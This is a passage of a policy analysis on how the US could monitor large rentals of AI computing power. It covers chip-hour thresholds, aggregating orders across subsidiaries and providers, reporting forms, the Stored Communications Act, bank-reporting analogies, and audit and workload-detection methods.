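Spending is the easiest measure to audit, and it roughly tracks a customer's ability to pay for compliance. But if the price of compute halves, customers can buy twice as much before reaching a $100 million threshold. Spending can also understate how much compute large customers use, because they negotiate discounts and some receive compute from investors in place of cash.

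Chip-hours over a rolling 12 months seem to be the best main measure. Providers already record them, and BIS could publish a table that converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents so that every provider counts the same way. A second limit on chips held at once would give earlier warning of a very large cluster.

### Who adds up the orders?

A company can easily evade a threshold if it can rent through subsidiaries that count as separate customers. If the Singapore company set up eight subsidiaries and each rented 1,000 chips from the same provider, each would use only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule therefore needs to define when separate companies count as one customer.

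One option, based on the parent-company test in the November rule and the Senate bill, is to add up everything rented by companies with the same ultimate parent. Another is to follow BIS's Affiliates Rule. As the Federal Register (2025) describes it, the rule extends restrictions to any company that is at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies on the Entity List, and adds their stakes together. It would therefore cover a business owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another.

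The ultimate parent is the better starting point for adding up compute, because the total is then attributed to one entity. Combined ownership would help with joint ventures that have no single parent. BIS published the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 and suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, so there was little time to see how well companies could apply it.

Someone also has to add up orders across providers, and there are four candidates:

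- **The provider.** It can combine accounts belonging to one corporate group, but it sees only its own sales. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for finding a single customer behind several accounts.
- **Providers together.** They could compare customer lists, though competition law makes this delicate. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that finds the names common to two lists without revealing the rest. In its basic form it would show that two providers share a customer, but not how much the customer rents in total.
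- **The customer.** It is the only party that knows everything it has ordered. It could declare its total to each provider, with penalties for lying, but a dishonest customer might take the risk.
- **The government.** It could add up reports from all providers if they identified each customer's parent in the same way.

The government is the best choice, with the customer's declaration as a check. But this works only if providers report customers well before they reach the level that concerns the government. If that level were 10²⁶ FLOP and providers reported anyone above 10²⁵, the reports would include all four of the Singapore company's orders. To use the same total without being reported, the company would need at least ten providers.

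### Does compute still show who matters?

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation) or fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 1 per cent is about what 320 H100s can do in 90 days, for roughly $1.4 million.

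This is a serious problem for a regime meant to keep a particular ability from a country. If the compute needed for that ability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ within three years to keep covering it. It is less of a problem for a regime meant to find the leading developers. They also adopt the efficient methods, but they usually use the compute they save to build better models, so they remain among the largest customers.

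Lower thresholds are also easier to enforce on rented chips than on hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a violation falls, monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips will remain workable, but finding hidden facilities will become intractable. Providers have invoices for small rentals as well as large ones, whether for 80 chips or 8,000. But a lower threshold requires them to check more customers, many of them harmless.

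#### Inference and reinforcement learning

Most thresholds count only training compute, but a model can also perform better by using more compute to answer, for example by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and picking the best. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* found no duty tied to this kind of compute, called inference compute, in the thresholds of the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked order or Britain's emerging rules. In its example, an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more inference compute. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for a first screening, but not enough on their own.

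Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model attempts a problem many times, and the developer trains it on the attempts that score well. Much of the compute goes into producing these attempts, which can look like ordinary inference from outside.

A chip-hour threshold avoids this difficulty because it counts all uses of the chips. But it also covers large businesses that never train a model. Under the same assumptions about speed and utilisation, a company running a chatbot on 8,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Reporting its total usage would be a modest burden, but requiring a licence on that basis would be hard to justify. Chip-hours also give no information about models that people run on their own computers.

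#### Training across several sites

Developers prefer to train on one large cluster because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connections between distant sites are slower. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because a distant machine can receive a copy of the model, produce attempts at a task and send back the results without constant contact with the others. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2025 using reinforcement learning on computers around the world.

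A rule that counts chips building by building could miss a project like this. The November rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together. A regime that counts each customer's chip-hours would go further, since 8,000 chips produce the same total in one building or in 20. Customers also could not avoid such a regime by splitting the work among providers, as long as each share was large enough to report.

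A project that trains a model on many people's pooled computers is harder to cover, because there may be no single customer and no rental contract. INTELLECT-2 was trained this way, but it began with an existing model and was far smaller than the leading systems of its day. Pooled projects are a reason to review the threshold regularly, but large rentals still matter for now.

#### Companies that use their own chips

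A rule limited to rentals would not cover models that Google and Meta train on their own hardware, and it would give other companies a reason to buy hardware instead of renting it. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by calling its usage internal. The simplest remedy is to treat the company's own AI division as a customer, with data-centre staff recording its chip-hours as they would for an outside tenant.

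Covering internal use matters much more for monitoring AI development than for denying compute to rivals, because export controls already apply when a foreign company buys advanced chips. Egan and Heim point out that such a rule would probably need new legal authority.

The owners of most large stocks of AI chips are known. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. It had located the facilities for only 15 per cent of all the chips.

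Finding a hidden cluster would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. If the Singapore company bought 8,000 chips and hid them in an ordinary building, satellites might miss them, and no rule about renting would solve that problem.

### An illustrative set of tiers

The tiers below illustrate how these choices could fit together. No bill or agency has proposed them. The amounts are H100-equivalent hours over 12 months for a whole corporate group, including its use of its own chips. Every business customer for advanced AI chips would state where its ultimate parent is based. The last column applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, the same test as in the November export rule.

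| H100-equivalent hours in 12 months | Most that this would buy | Most customers | Customers linked to Macau or D:5 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 million | About 570 chips all year, for $10 million | Ordinary account checks | Provider keeps a running total |
| 5 to 50 million | About 5,700 chips all year, for $100 million | Provider reports the customer, its parent and its total | The same, plus the customer's stated purpose |
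| Over 50 million, added across providers | No upper limit | Customer also states its purpose | The same, but before the rental starts |

At 16-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, the two thresholds equal about 7 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Existing licence requirements would still apply, so a foreign data centre would need a licence for many of the rentals in the last column.

Each of the Singapore company's four orders is for 17.3 million hours, which falls in the middle tier. The company reaches the top tier only when at least three of the orders are added together, so reports from the two American providers would not be enough. The government would also need a report from Malaysia or Japan, or an honest declaration from the company.

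Providers should count the hours in a contract when the customer signs it, and add any unplanned usage later. If they counted only the hours already used, the four orders would not pass 50 million until the 66th day, with less than four weeks left.

The exact figures are partly arbitrary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides companies at a single point. If the top tier began at exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, the Singapore company's four orders, at 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would narrowly miss it. A Defense Production Act survey of the largest providers would show how many customers fall into each tier.

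## What would providers have to report, and to whom?

A compute-access regime would need routine threshold reports, because a threshold is of no use to a government unless providers report the customers who pass it. It would probably also need suspicion reports, in which a provider describes conduct that the customer could not explain, and incident reports, in which a provider tells the government about a particular harmful event, such as the theft of a customer's model.

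No US law requires compute providers to report when a tenant crosses a set threshold or seems suspicious. The design in the table draws on bank rules, the Commerce Department's 2024 customer-identification proposal and a US law on cyberattacks.

| | Threshold report | Suspicion report | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A corporate group contracts for more than 5 million H100-equivalent hours in 12 months | The customer cannot explain a mismatch between what it declared and what it does | Stolen model weights, hijacked accounts, or a barred customer using the chips |
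| Contents | Customer, parent, amount, dates, site and, for some customers, purpose | What the provider noticed, what it asked and how the customer answered | What happened, which chips and customers it affected, and how the provider responded |
| Deadline | 15 days after signing, or before the rental starts for the largest customers linked to Macau or D:5 countries | 30 days after the provider notices | 72 hours, with a full account later |
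| Recipient | The regime's supervisor | The supervisor, which can pass it to investigators | The supervisor and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| Retention | Five years after the rental ends | Five years after filing | Five years after filing |
| Confidentiality | The customer gets a copy, and the public sees only totals | Nobody may tell the customer | Affected customers learn of it, unless investigators ask for a delay |
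| What it adds to a KYC file | Quantity | Conduct | Harm |

US banks also have 15 days to report large cash transactions and usually 30 days to report suspicious ones. The 72-hour deadline comes from a 2022 law that directs CISA to collect reports of serious cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. The five-year retention period also follows bank rules. Keeping records that long is useful because investigators may not learn that a model is dangerous until long after its developer has stopped renting compute.

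Suspicion is the hardest reporting trigger to define. A large order should not be enough, because large orders are normal business. A provider would have better grounds for suspicion if a customer said it would only run finished models but appears to be training one, pays through an unrelated company, or keeps opening accounts just below the threshold.

### A threshold report for one order

The form below covers one of the Singapore company's two American orders, assuming the provider signs the contract on 1 February 2027 and supplies actual H100s.

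| Field | Entry | Where the provider gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The Singapore company and its registration number | Account records |
| Ultimate parent | Name of the Chinese company, headquartered in China | Customer's declaration, which the provider checks |
| Reseller | None | Contract |
| Chips and site | 8,000 H100s in one networked cluster in Virginia | Provider's own records |
| Period | 1 March to 29 May 2027 | Contract |
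| Amount | 17.28 million H100-equivalent hours | Chips multiplied by hours |
| Group's 12-month total with this provider | 17.28 million hours | Billing |
| Rentals from other providers | 51.84 million hours from three providers | Customer's declaration |
| Stated purpose | Training a translation model | Customer's declaration |
| Actual use, added in June | 16.4 million hours, probably training | Billing and usage data |

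The form leaves out the price, the staff's login addresses and anything about the customer's code or data. This partly answers the complaint several technology trade groups made to the Commerce Department in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), that providers do not readily have information on customers' AI training or cybersecurity practices. The provider would copy most entries from its own records and ask the customer for the rest.

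This form alone describes about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the level that has worried American lawmakers. An agency with all four forms would see that the same Chinese parent company had rented 32,000 chips for the same 90 days. That is enough for about 10²⁶ FLOP, and at most 2.5 × 10²⁶ if the chips ran at full 16-bit speed.

The agency could also narrow down what the company was doing. Training one model from scratch across three countries would be slow, so the company was probably either training several separate models or running one reinforcement-learning project. The agency could not tell which from the forms. But if the company told one provider that it was training a translation model and another that it was ranking videos, an official could ask why the descriptions differed.

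The field for other rentals makes splitting an order risky. If the company writes "none" on all four forms, it makes four false statements, which the agency can detect by comparing the forms.

### The law that stands in the way

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 could make it illegal for an American provider to file these reports. The Act bars providers from giving customers' records to the government unless an exception applies or the government uses a subpoena, court order or warrant. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information that people give to a third party, such as a bank or an email company, and the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that Congress passed the Act to add some protection.

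The Act's wording fits AI compute well, although Congress had early email and data-processing services in mind. It covers anyone who offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out that this closely matches the department's definition of IaaS. Richard Salgado used to run Google's law-enforcement and information-security work, and Robert Litt was the top lawyer for the US Director of National Intelligence. They concluded that the 2024 proposal would order providers to hand over records that the Act appears to forbid them to disclose.

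The proposal rested on the emergency powers in IEEPA, which let the president demand records. Salgado and Litt argue that the Stored Communications Act should prevail because it is later and specifically about customer records, while IEEPA is a general law from the 1970s. This seems right, though no court has decided the question for compute. Their argument makes IEEPA a weaker basis for routine reports than its wording on records suggests. A Defense Production Act survey of providers' biggest customers would face a similar objection.

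The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, reached the same conclusion in its comments on the proposal. It added that the Act's emergency exception applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which a normal rental does not create. The government could get names, addresses and payment details with a subpoena, but might need a court order for login addresses.

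There are several partial ways around the Act without a new law:

- **Totals without names.** The Justice Department's position, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that providers can share aggregate data that does not identify any customer. BIS could ask how much compute Chinese-owned customers rented last quarter. But totals would not show that the Singapore company had split its order, and if one tenant such as ByteDance accounts for most of a total, the total may identify it.
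- **Consent.** The Act allows disclosure when the customer agrees. A provider could write threshold reports into its contracts for large clusters, where the two sides negotiate terms anyway. It is less clear that a court would accept the consent as genuine if the government had made every provider demand it.
- **Subpoenas.** The Defense Production Act lets the government obtain information by subpoena as well as by rule. This could work for a survey of a dozen providers, but chip counts and hours may go beyond the basic details that a subpoena can reach.
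- **Private arrangements.** A company that builds a data centre for a single tenant might argue that it does not serve the public. The argument is untested, and a weak one for Amazon or Microsoft.

Incident reports are less of a problem. A provider can describe many incidents without naming a customer, and the Act already lets it disclose customer records to protect its own rights or property.

The Act probably does not bind a Japanese company that runs its own data centre in Osaka, though Japanese privacy law would apply. BIS could therefore require the company to report monthly on named tenants as a condition of its chip licence, while an American provider in Virginia might break the law by voluntarily reporting the same information.

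### What the Cloud Security Act would change

The Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced on 26 June 2026, would add an exception to the Stored Communications Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes its purpose as "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government relating to specified foreign entities" and gives its introduction date as 30 June. The House referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee.

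*Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes a bill under which cloud providers could voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers associated with US adversaries are misusing their services. Gottheimer said that the bill "gives American companies the legal clarity they need to do the right thing".

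In the same announcement, which the House Select Committee on China also published, Moolenaar said the bill would require cloud platforms to protect their products by "simply verifying the identity of their users". His description does not match the bill's stated purpose or Gottheimer's explanation. The bill would permit reports but would not give KYC rules a new statutory basis.

The bill refers to two parts of the Stored Communications Act, one on the contents of customers' communications and the other on records about customers. It apparently adds an exception to both, since Gottheimer's office complains that current law restricts disclosure of "customer content or records". A compute-access regime needs only the records. An exception for contents could let a provider with access to a customer's code or training data pass them on, which would intrude on the customer much more than reporting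 chip-hours.

Gottheimer had drafted a stricter bill, which was unnumbered, in January. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would make American IaaS providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers. They would also have to notify the intelligence agencies and CISA whenever an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" used their services. The draft takes that term from the tax code, where it includes companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The June bill also takes the term from the tax code, so it would probably cover the Singapore company if the Chinese parent owns more than half of it.

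Neither version would produce threshold reports. The January draft covers the customer's identity but not how much compute it rents. Under the June bill, a provider would report only if it suspected something, and the Singapore company's four providers would have little reason to, because each sees a solvent customer with an ordinary $35 million contract.

### Should reporting be voluntary?

Voluntary reporting has some advantages. Congress would not have to define suspicion in advance, and providers would have little reason to send reports they thought worthless. It could also start as soon as the law changed, without a long rulemaking.

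The main weakness of voluntary reporting is that a provider that reports a large tenant risks losing the contract to a rival that does not. Reports would also come from the most careful providers, while a customer with something to hide would look for the least careful. Banks largely ignored even compulsory reporting until regulators enforced it.

Protection from liability matters under either approach, because a customer can sue a provider that breaks the Stored Communications Act. *§ 8.03 Stored Communications Act (SCA)*, a chapter in a legal reference work, describes immunity for disclosures that follow the Act's procedures and a complete defence for relying in good faith on a warrant, court order or similar process. A provider that sends the Commerce Department an unprompted tip about a customer has no such document to rely on.

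The Cloud Security Act's exception would remove claims under the 1986 Act for the reports it covers, but a customer might still sue for breach of a confidentiality clause. Banks have broader protection because federal law shields them from customers' lawsuits, including contract claims, over both voluntary and compulsory reports of suspicious activity. IEEPA also protects people who follow its rules in good faith. That protection might spare a provider from paying damages for following a rule like the 2024 proposal, but it would not make the rule lawful.

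It seems best to make threshold and incident reports compulsory and suspicion reports voluntary at first. Providers can calculate whether a contract exceeds 5 million hours, so a duty to report it is easy to follow and enforce. Suspicion requires judgement, and a duty to report it brings problems that banks know well. It would still help to require providers to ask why when a customer's usage does not match their declaration, and to keep the answer on file.

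### What banks' reports have achieved

American banks and other financial businesses send the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) two main kinds of report. Currency transaction reports work like threshold reports because they cover cash transactions above $10,000, while suspicious-activity reports depend on the filer's judgement. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

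Investigators searched the data more than 63.9 million times during the year. Most of the searches were by federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems. The IRS (2026) reports that its criminal investigators searched the data in 94 per cent of their cases, and that there was a filing on the main subject in nearly 89 per cent of their investigations.

Those percentages overstate the reports' usefulness. Over 26 million reports are filed a year, so many business owners will have one on file whether or not it is useful. A stricter measure is the share of investigations that began with a report, which was 11.7 per cent. According to FinCEN, about nine in ten of these began with a suspicious-activity report and about one in ten with a routine currency report, which is roughly 10 per cent and 1 per cent of all the IRS's criminal investigations.

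The share of reports that investigators use is harder to find. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes, including financial crime and terrorism, list about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports that named people under investigation, roughly 0.4 per cent of the year's total. This understates the reports' usefulness, because hundreds of other agencies also use the data and a report may become relevant years later. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 86 per cent said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination, though FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

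The penalties probably lead banks to over-report. A bank can face an enormous fine for missing a money launderer but usually loses only staff time by filing a pointless report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. The cautious choice is to file whenever in doubt, which lawyers call defensive reporting. The official figures do not show how much of the growth in reports since 2022 is defensive and how much reflects more fraud.

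Compute providers would have the same incentive if a suspicion duty came with heavy fines, but they would file far fewer reports. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Even if customers rented all of them for a full year, that would allow at most about 35,000 rentals of 5 million chip-hours each. Officials could read every threshold report, which nobody can do with 21.5 million cash reports.

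Cash reporting is also a possible model for catching split orders. A bank must add up a customer's cash transactions over a day, even across branches and accounts. About two-thirds of the IRS's new investigations involved a subject with a currency report, and 89.1 per cent of those had at least one report that combined several transactions. Nearly half of all new investigations had a subject with a report for under $20,000. Reports just above the threshold are often useful evidence, which supports setting the reporting level for compute well below the amount that causes concern.

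Threshold reports are more worth collecting for compute than the 1 per cent figure might suggest. A large compute rental seldom looks suspicious in itself, so oversight has to rely more on adding up quantities than it does in banking.

#### Keeping a report secret from the customer

Banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them for suspicious activity. The ban stops customers from moving their money or destroying evidence, and it protects the employee who filed the report. It also means that a customer who loses an account after a mistaken report may never learn why.

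Keeping reports of suspicious compute use secret makes sense for the same reasons, but it would be harder. A provider has few customers who rent thousands of chips, and it would normally ask one of them about odd usage before reporting it, so the customer could guess that a report would follow. The provider could reduce this risk by asking all large customers similar questions on a fixed schedule.

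A threshold report does not need such secrecy because it contains no accusation. A customer who receives a copy can also correct errors in the parent company's name or the reported hours.

In some cases the government could question providers instead of waiting for them to report. Under a procedure called section 314(a), FinCEN sends financial institutions the names of people whom investigators reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and the institutions search their accounts for them. In fiscal 2025 it sent 6,883 names and received 64,259 matches, about nine per name. BIS could similarly ask every large provider whether it served a particular Chinese parent company. This would reveal the Singapore company's American orders quickly, but only if somebody already suspected the parent. It would also need its own exception to the Stored Communications Act.

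### Privacy and trade secrets

The Center for Democracy & Technology objected to the 2024 proposal partly because providers would have had to keep personal data on every foreign customer, however small. The group argued that this was disproportionate to the risk, conflicted with European data-protection principles and would create an attractive target for the hackers the rule was meant to stop. It warned that a leak could endanger journalists and dissidents. The rule would also have burdened Americans, many of whom would have had to show a passport or similar document to prove their status.

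The group proposed that providers destroy identity documents promptly after checking them, and that the government require less data, kept for a shorter time. A high threshold addresses much of the objection, because few private individuals rent $10 million of compute in a year, and a threshold report needs the names of a company and its parent but no copies of passports.

Another safeguard would limit who can see the reports. FinCEN gives 464 federal, state and local agencies access to its search tool, and access to a compute register could become as broad unless the law prevents it. Congress could restrict access to a short list of agencies, require a record of every search and forbid unrelated uses such as immigration enforcement. Where the reports go first also matters, because customers will probably object more to Gottheimer's January draft, which sends reports to intelligence agencies,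 than to a system run by a civilian regulator.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that the 2024 proposal could make senior managers personally liable for breaches. Personal liability would encourage defensive reporting, so fining the company and reserving personal penalties for people who knowingly falsify a report would be better.

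Trade secrets are a more serious problem for large tenants. A rival who learned from a report that a developer had booked 100,000 chips from March to August could estimate roughly how big the developer's next model will be and when to expect it. Foreign intelligence services would want the same information. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets that companies give the government, but it does not protect the reports from hackers.

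The supervisor could reduce the damage by collecting hours in bands, such as 5 to 10 million, for customers far below the top tier. It would need exact figures only when a customer's combined orders might reach that tier. It could also store stated purposes separately from customers' names and publish totals by country several months late. CCIA's members would go further and limit the AI reports to customers from countries of concern, to avoid straining relations with allies. That would protect most trade secrets, but the supervisor would learn nothing about a Chinese-owned company that had convinced its provider it was Singaporean.

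## What audit and inspection rights would it need?

Everything in a threshold report comes from the provider or its customer. A provider could under-report a valued customer's chips, and a customer could lie about who owns it. To check the report, a supervisor could read the provider's records, examine its compliance system, inspect the data centre, or obtain evidence about what the customer ran. These rights are listed from least to most intrusive, and the table applies them to one of the Singapore company's two American orders, for 8,000 H100s in Virginia.

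| Right | What the auditor sees | What it could prove about the order | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Contracts, invoices, chip-hour logs, the customer's declarations | The company paid for 8,000 chips for 90 days and used 16.4 million chip-hours | Whether the declared parent and purpose are true |
| Compliance system | Procedures, staff, past decisions, sample files | Whether the provider really checked who owns the company | What the customer did with the chips |
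| Data centre | Chips, serial numbers, cabling, power meters | The chips exist, and their cabling makes them one cluster | Who logged in and what they ran |
| Workload evidence | Usage readings, power measurements and, rarely, code or data | The chips were probably training a model | What kind of model, unless someone reads the code or data |

The right to see records would be the most useful. A provider would find it hard to falsify its records consistently, because they should match the customer's bank payments, the chip seller's invoices and the electricity bill. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so this order would draw about 8 megawatts. A provider that reported only 4,000 of the chips would have to explain the other 4 megawatts.

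To examine a compliance system, an auditor might pick 50 large customers at random and retrace their ownership. One missed parent company could be bad luck, but ten would suggest that the provider's reports are generally unreliable. The auditor could also ask staff to show how they would notice eight subsidiaries of one company that each rent 1,000 chips.

Both rights conflict with the Stored Communications Act. A government official who opens a named customer's contract is receiving customer records, just as if the provider had sent them in a report. Any exception Congress writes for reports should cover audits too.

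### What a provider can measure without reading customer data

In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave the first full account of what providers can learn about a customer's work from the outside. They distinguish compute accounting, which estimates how much computing a customer did, from workload classification, which tries to identify what kind it was.

Compute accounting can start from the bill. For the Virginia order, this gives the earlier estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. A more precise estimate would use measurements from the machines, such as the number of instructions each chip has executed, the data moving in and out of its memory, or its power draw. If these showed that the chips had averaged 30 per cent of their rated speed, the estimate would fall to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

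Heim and colleagues also want providers to record how fast a customer computes. A customer could train part of a model with one provider and then move to another, so that no provider sees a large total. The speed would still show that the customer was computing at the rate of a very large training run.

The layout of a data center's network helps narrow down what its chips are used for. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, whereas a company answering chatbot questions can use many small groups of machines. Traffic in and out of the building also helps, because a conventional training run exchanges little data with the outside world.

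This could settle whether the Singapore company is training several models or running one reinforcement-learning project across three countries, which the four threshold reports leave open. In a single project, the sites would have to keep sending each other updated copies of the model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Regular transfers of that size between Virginia, Malaysia and Japan would point to one project. Providers already meter such traffic, sometimes for billing. An auditor would need traffic records from at least two of the sites to be confident.

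### How reliably can anyone recognise training?

Research since 2024 has made workload classification look more practical, though nobody has tested it on clusters of the size that matters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

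They then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the software in response. The software's accuracy on new disguises averaged 92 per cent. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied how the software worked, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent. When training ran on several chips at once, it caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised runs.

Detection should hold up fairly well because training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing the text, and the extra computation uses energy. A customer can spread the work out or mix it with other jobs to hide the training, but the training then takes longer, which would be expensive for someone paying $35 million for 90 days of chips.

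Still, the largest machine in these tests had eight chips, a thousandth of the Virginia order. The software also flagged about 3 per cent of innocent work. If that rate held for whole customers, a single check of 500 companies that only run finished models would flag about 15 of them. A flag is therefore enough reason to question a customer, but not to suspend its account.

The results also depend on readings that nobody has falsified. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant does not control the underlying system that collects them. That is doubtful for a customer that rents bare machines and installs its own operating system. A provider that wants to deceive an inspector can replay readings from a harmless job. Rahman and Tajdari want chips to sign their own readings so that nobody can alter them on the way.

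An inspector could avoid the problem by bringing separate equipment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and used five-second recordings of the current to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. For three of the disguises, a detector that had not seen the one being tested caught at least 99 per cent of the runs. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule designed for that disguise.

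This method needs someone on site, probably for long periods. The experiment covered only one chip, running fairly small models. An inspector could put probes on a random sample of the 8,000 chips instead of all of them. If a tenth of the chips were secretly doing something else, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those about 96 per cent of the time. The customer must not be able to move the work elsewhere when the inspector arrives, which argues for unannounced visits.

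Neither classifier distinguishes one kind of model from another. The Singapore company says it is training a translation model, but both methods would confirm only that it is training a model. They also could not show whether ByteDance was using a cluster for a recommender system, which BIS exempts, because developers train recommender systems too. A chip-hour threshold does not depend on the type of work, so classification would mainly help catch a customer that declared only inference but was training models.

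#### What encryption hides

Customers can increasingly stop the provider from seeing their code and data. Under "confidential computing", the hardware encrypts a customer's work while it runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) dates Nvidia's version for AI chips to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the provider's system never holds the encryption keys. Encryption covers the links between chips as well as the memory, so the provider cannot read the customer's prompts, outputs or model weights.

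Encryption would make it pointless to order the provider to hand over a customer's model. Compute accounting would still work, because encryption does not hide how many chips the customer rents, for how long, or how much electricity the chips use. An external power probe should also still work, although Gargiulo and Kulp did not report testing one on encrypted jobs.

The same technology might eventually help inspectors. Before a protected chip starts work, it can produce a signed statement of its configuration and loaded software, which an outsider can verify. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use such tools to prove particular facts, for example that they ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 they considered that this needed further development, so a regime that began in 2027 should not depend on it.

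### What a chip location check would show

The Chip Security Act would address the narrower problem of exported chips going missing. Senator Tom Cotton's May 2025 version would bar advanced chips from leaving the United States without a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the December defence bill includes new duties on businesses to track their chips.

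One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the reply would rule out China, but it would not distinguish a data centre in southern Malaysia from one across the strait in Indonesia. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine.

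A chip in a box cannot respond, but the lack of a response would still be useful information if the buyer had said months earlier that the chip was in service.

Location checks would reveal nothing about the Singapore company, because its chips in Malaysia and Japan would still report the expected locations for all 90 days, no matter who was logged in to them. Cotton's bill would not cover the chips in Virginia unless someone exported them. Nvidia has also deployed its own technology, Fleet Intelligence, according to the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang presented it to the Senate as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, which is a different problem from remote access.

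### Existing inspection powers

#### BIS end-use checks

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS inspect a buyer before granting a licence and verify a shipment after it arrives. Export control officers at American embassies do much of this work. They ask to see the item, compare it with the export documents and question the company about how the item is used.

American officials have no police powers in Malaysia or Japan, so they cannot enter a company's site without its agreement, and they usually need the host government's help too. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along. For years it delayed many of the visits.

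BIS responded in October 2022 by setting deadlines. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. China allowed more checks after that, and BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List in August 2023. The threat of listing works best on companies that still want American goods, so a data centre that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to cooperate.

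An end-use check also covers only the day of the visit, and a data centre's tenants can change afterwards. To help monitor remote access, the visit would have to include a review of the data centre's customer records. BIS could make access to those records a condition of the operator's licence.

#### The validated end-user programme

Under BIS's validated end-user programme, which dates from 2007, foreign companies agree to inspections in advance. An approved company can receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment, and in return it accepts on-site reviews by American officials and reports to BIS.

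In autumn 2024, BIS opened the scheme to data centres. Applicants had to describe their ownership, their current and expected customers, their physical and network security, and the computing capacity they planned to install. Of the existing models, this is the closest to a compute-access regime for foreign data centres, because the operator discloses its tenants and agrees to visits before it receives the chips.

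It is unclear whether data centres can still use the programme. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced, replaced the 2024 version with two new types of approval. The November 2026 rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule's changes and amends the part of the regulations that contains the programme. This would most naturally restore the 2024 version, but BIS does not mention the programme in its summary of the rule.

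Approvals under the older, general scheme have not proved durable. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw them from the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. A data centre that opened its customer files in exchange for easy access to chips would want more certainty that its approval would last.

#### European inspections of banks' technology suppliers

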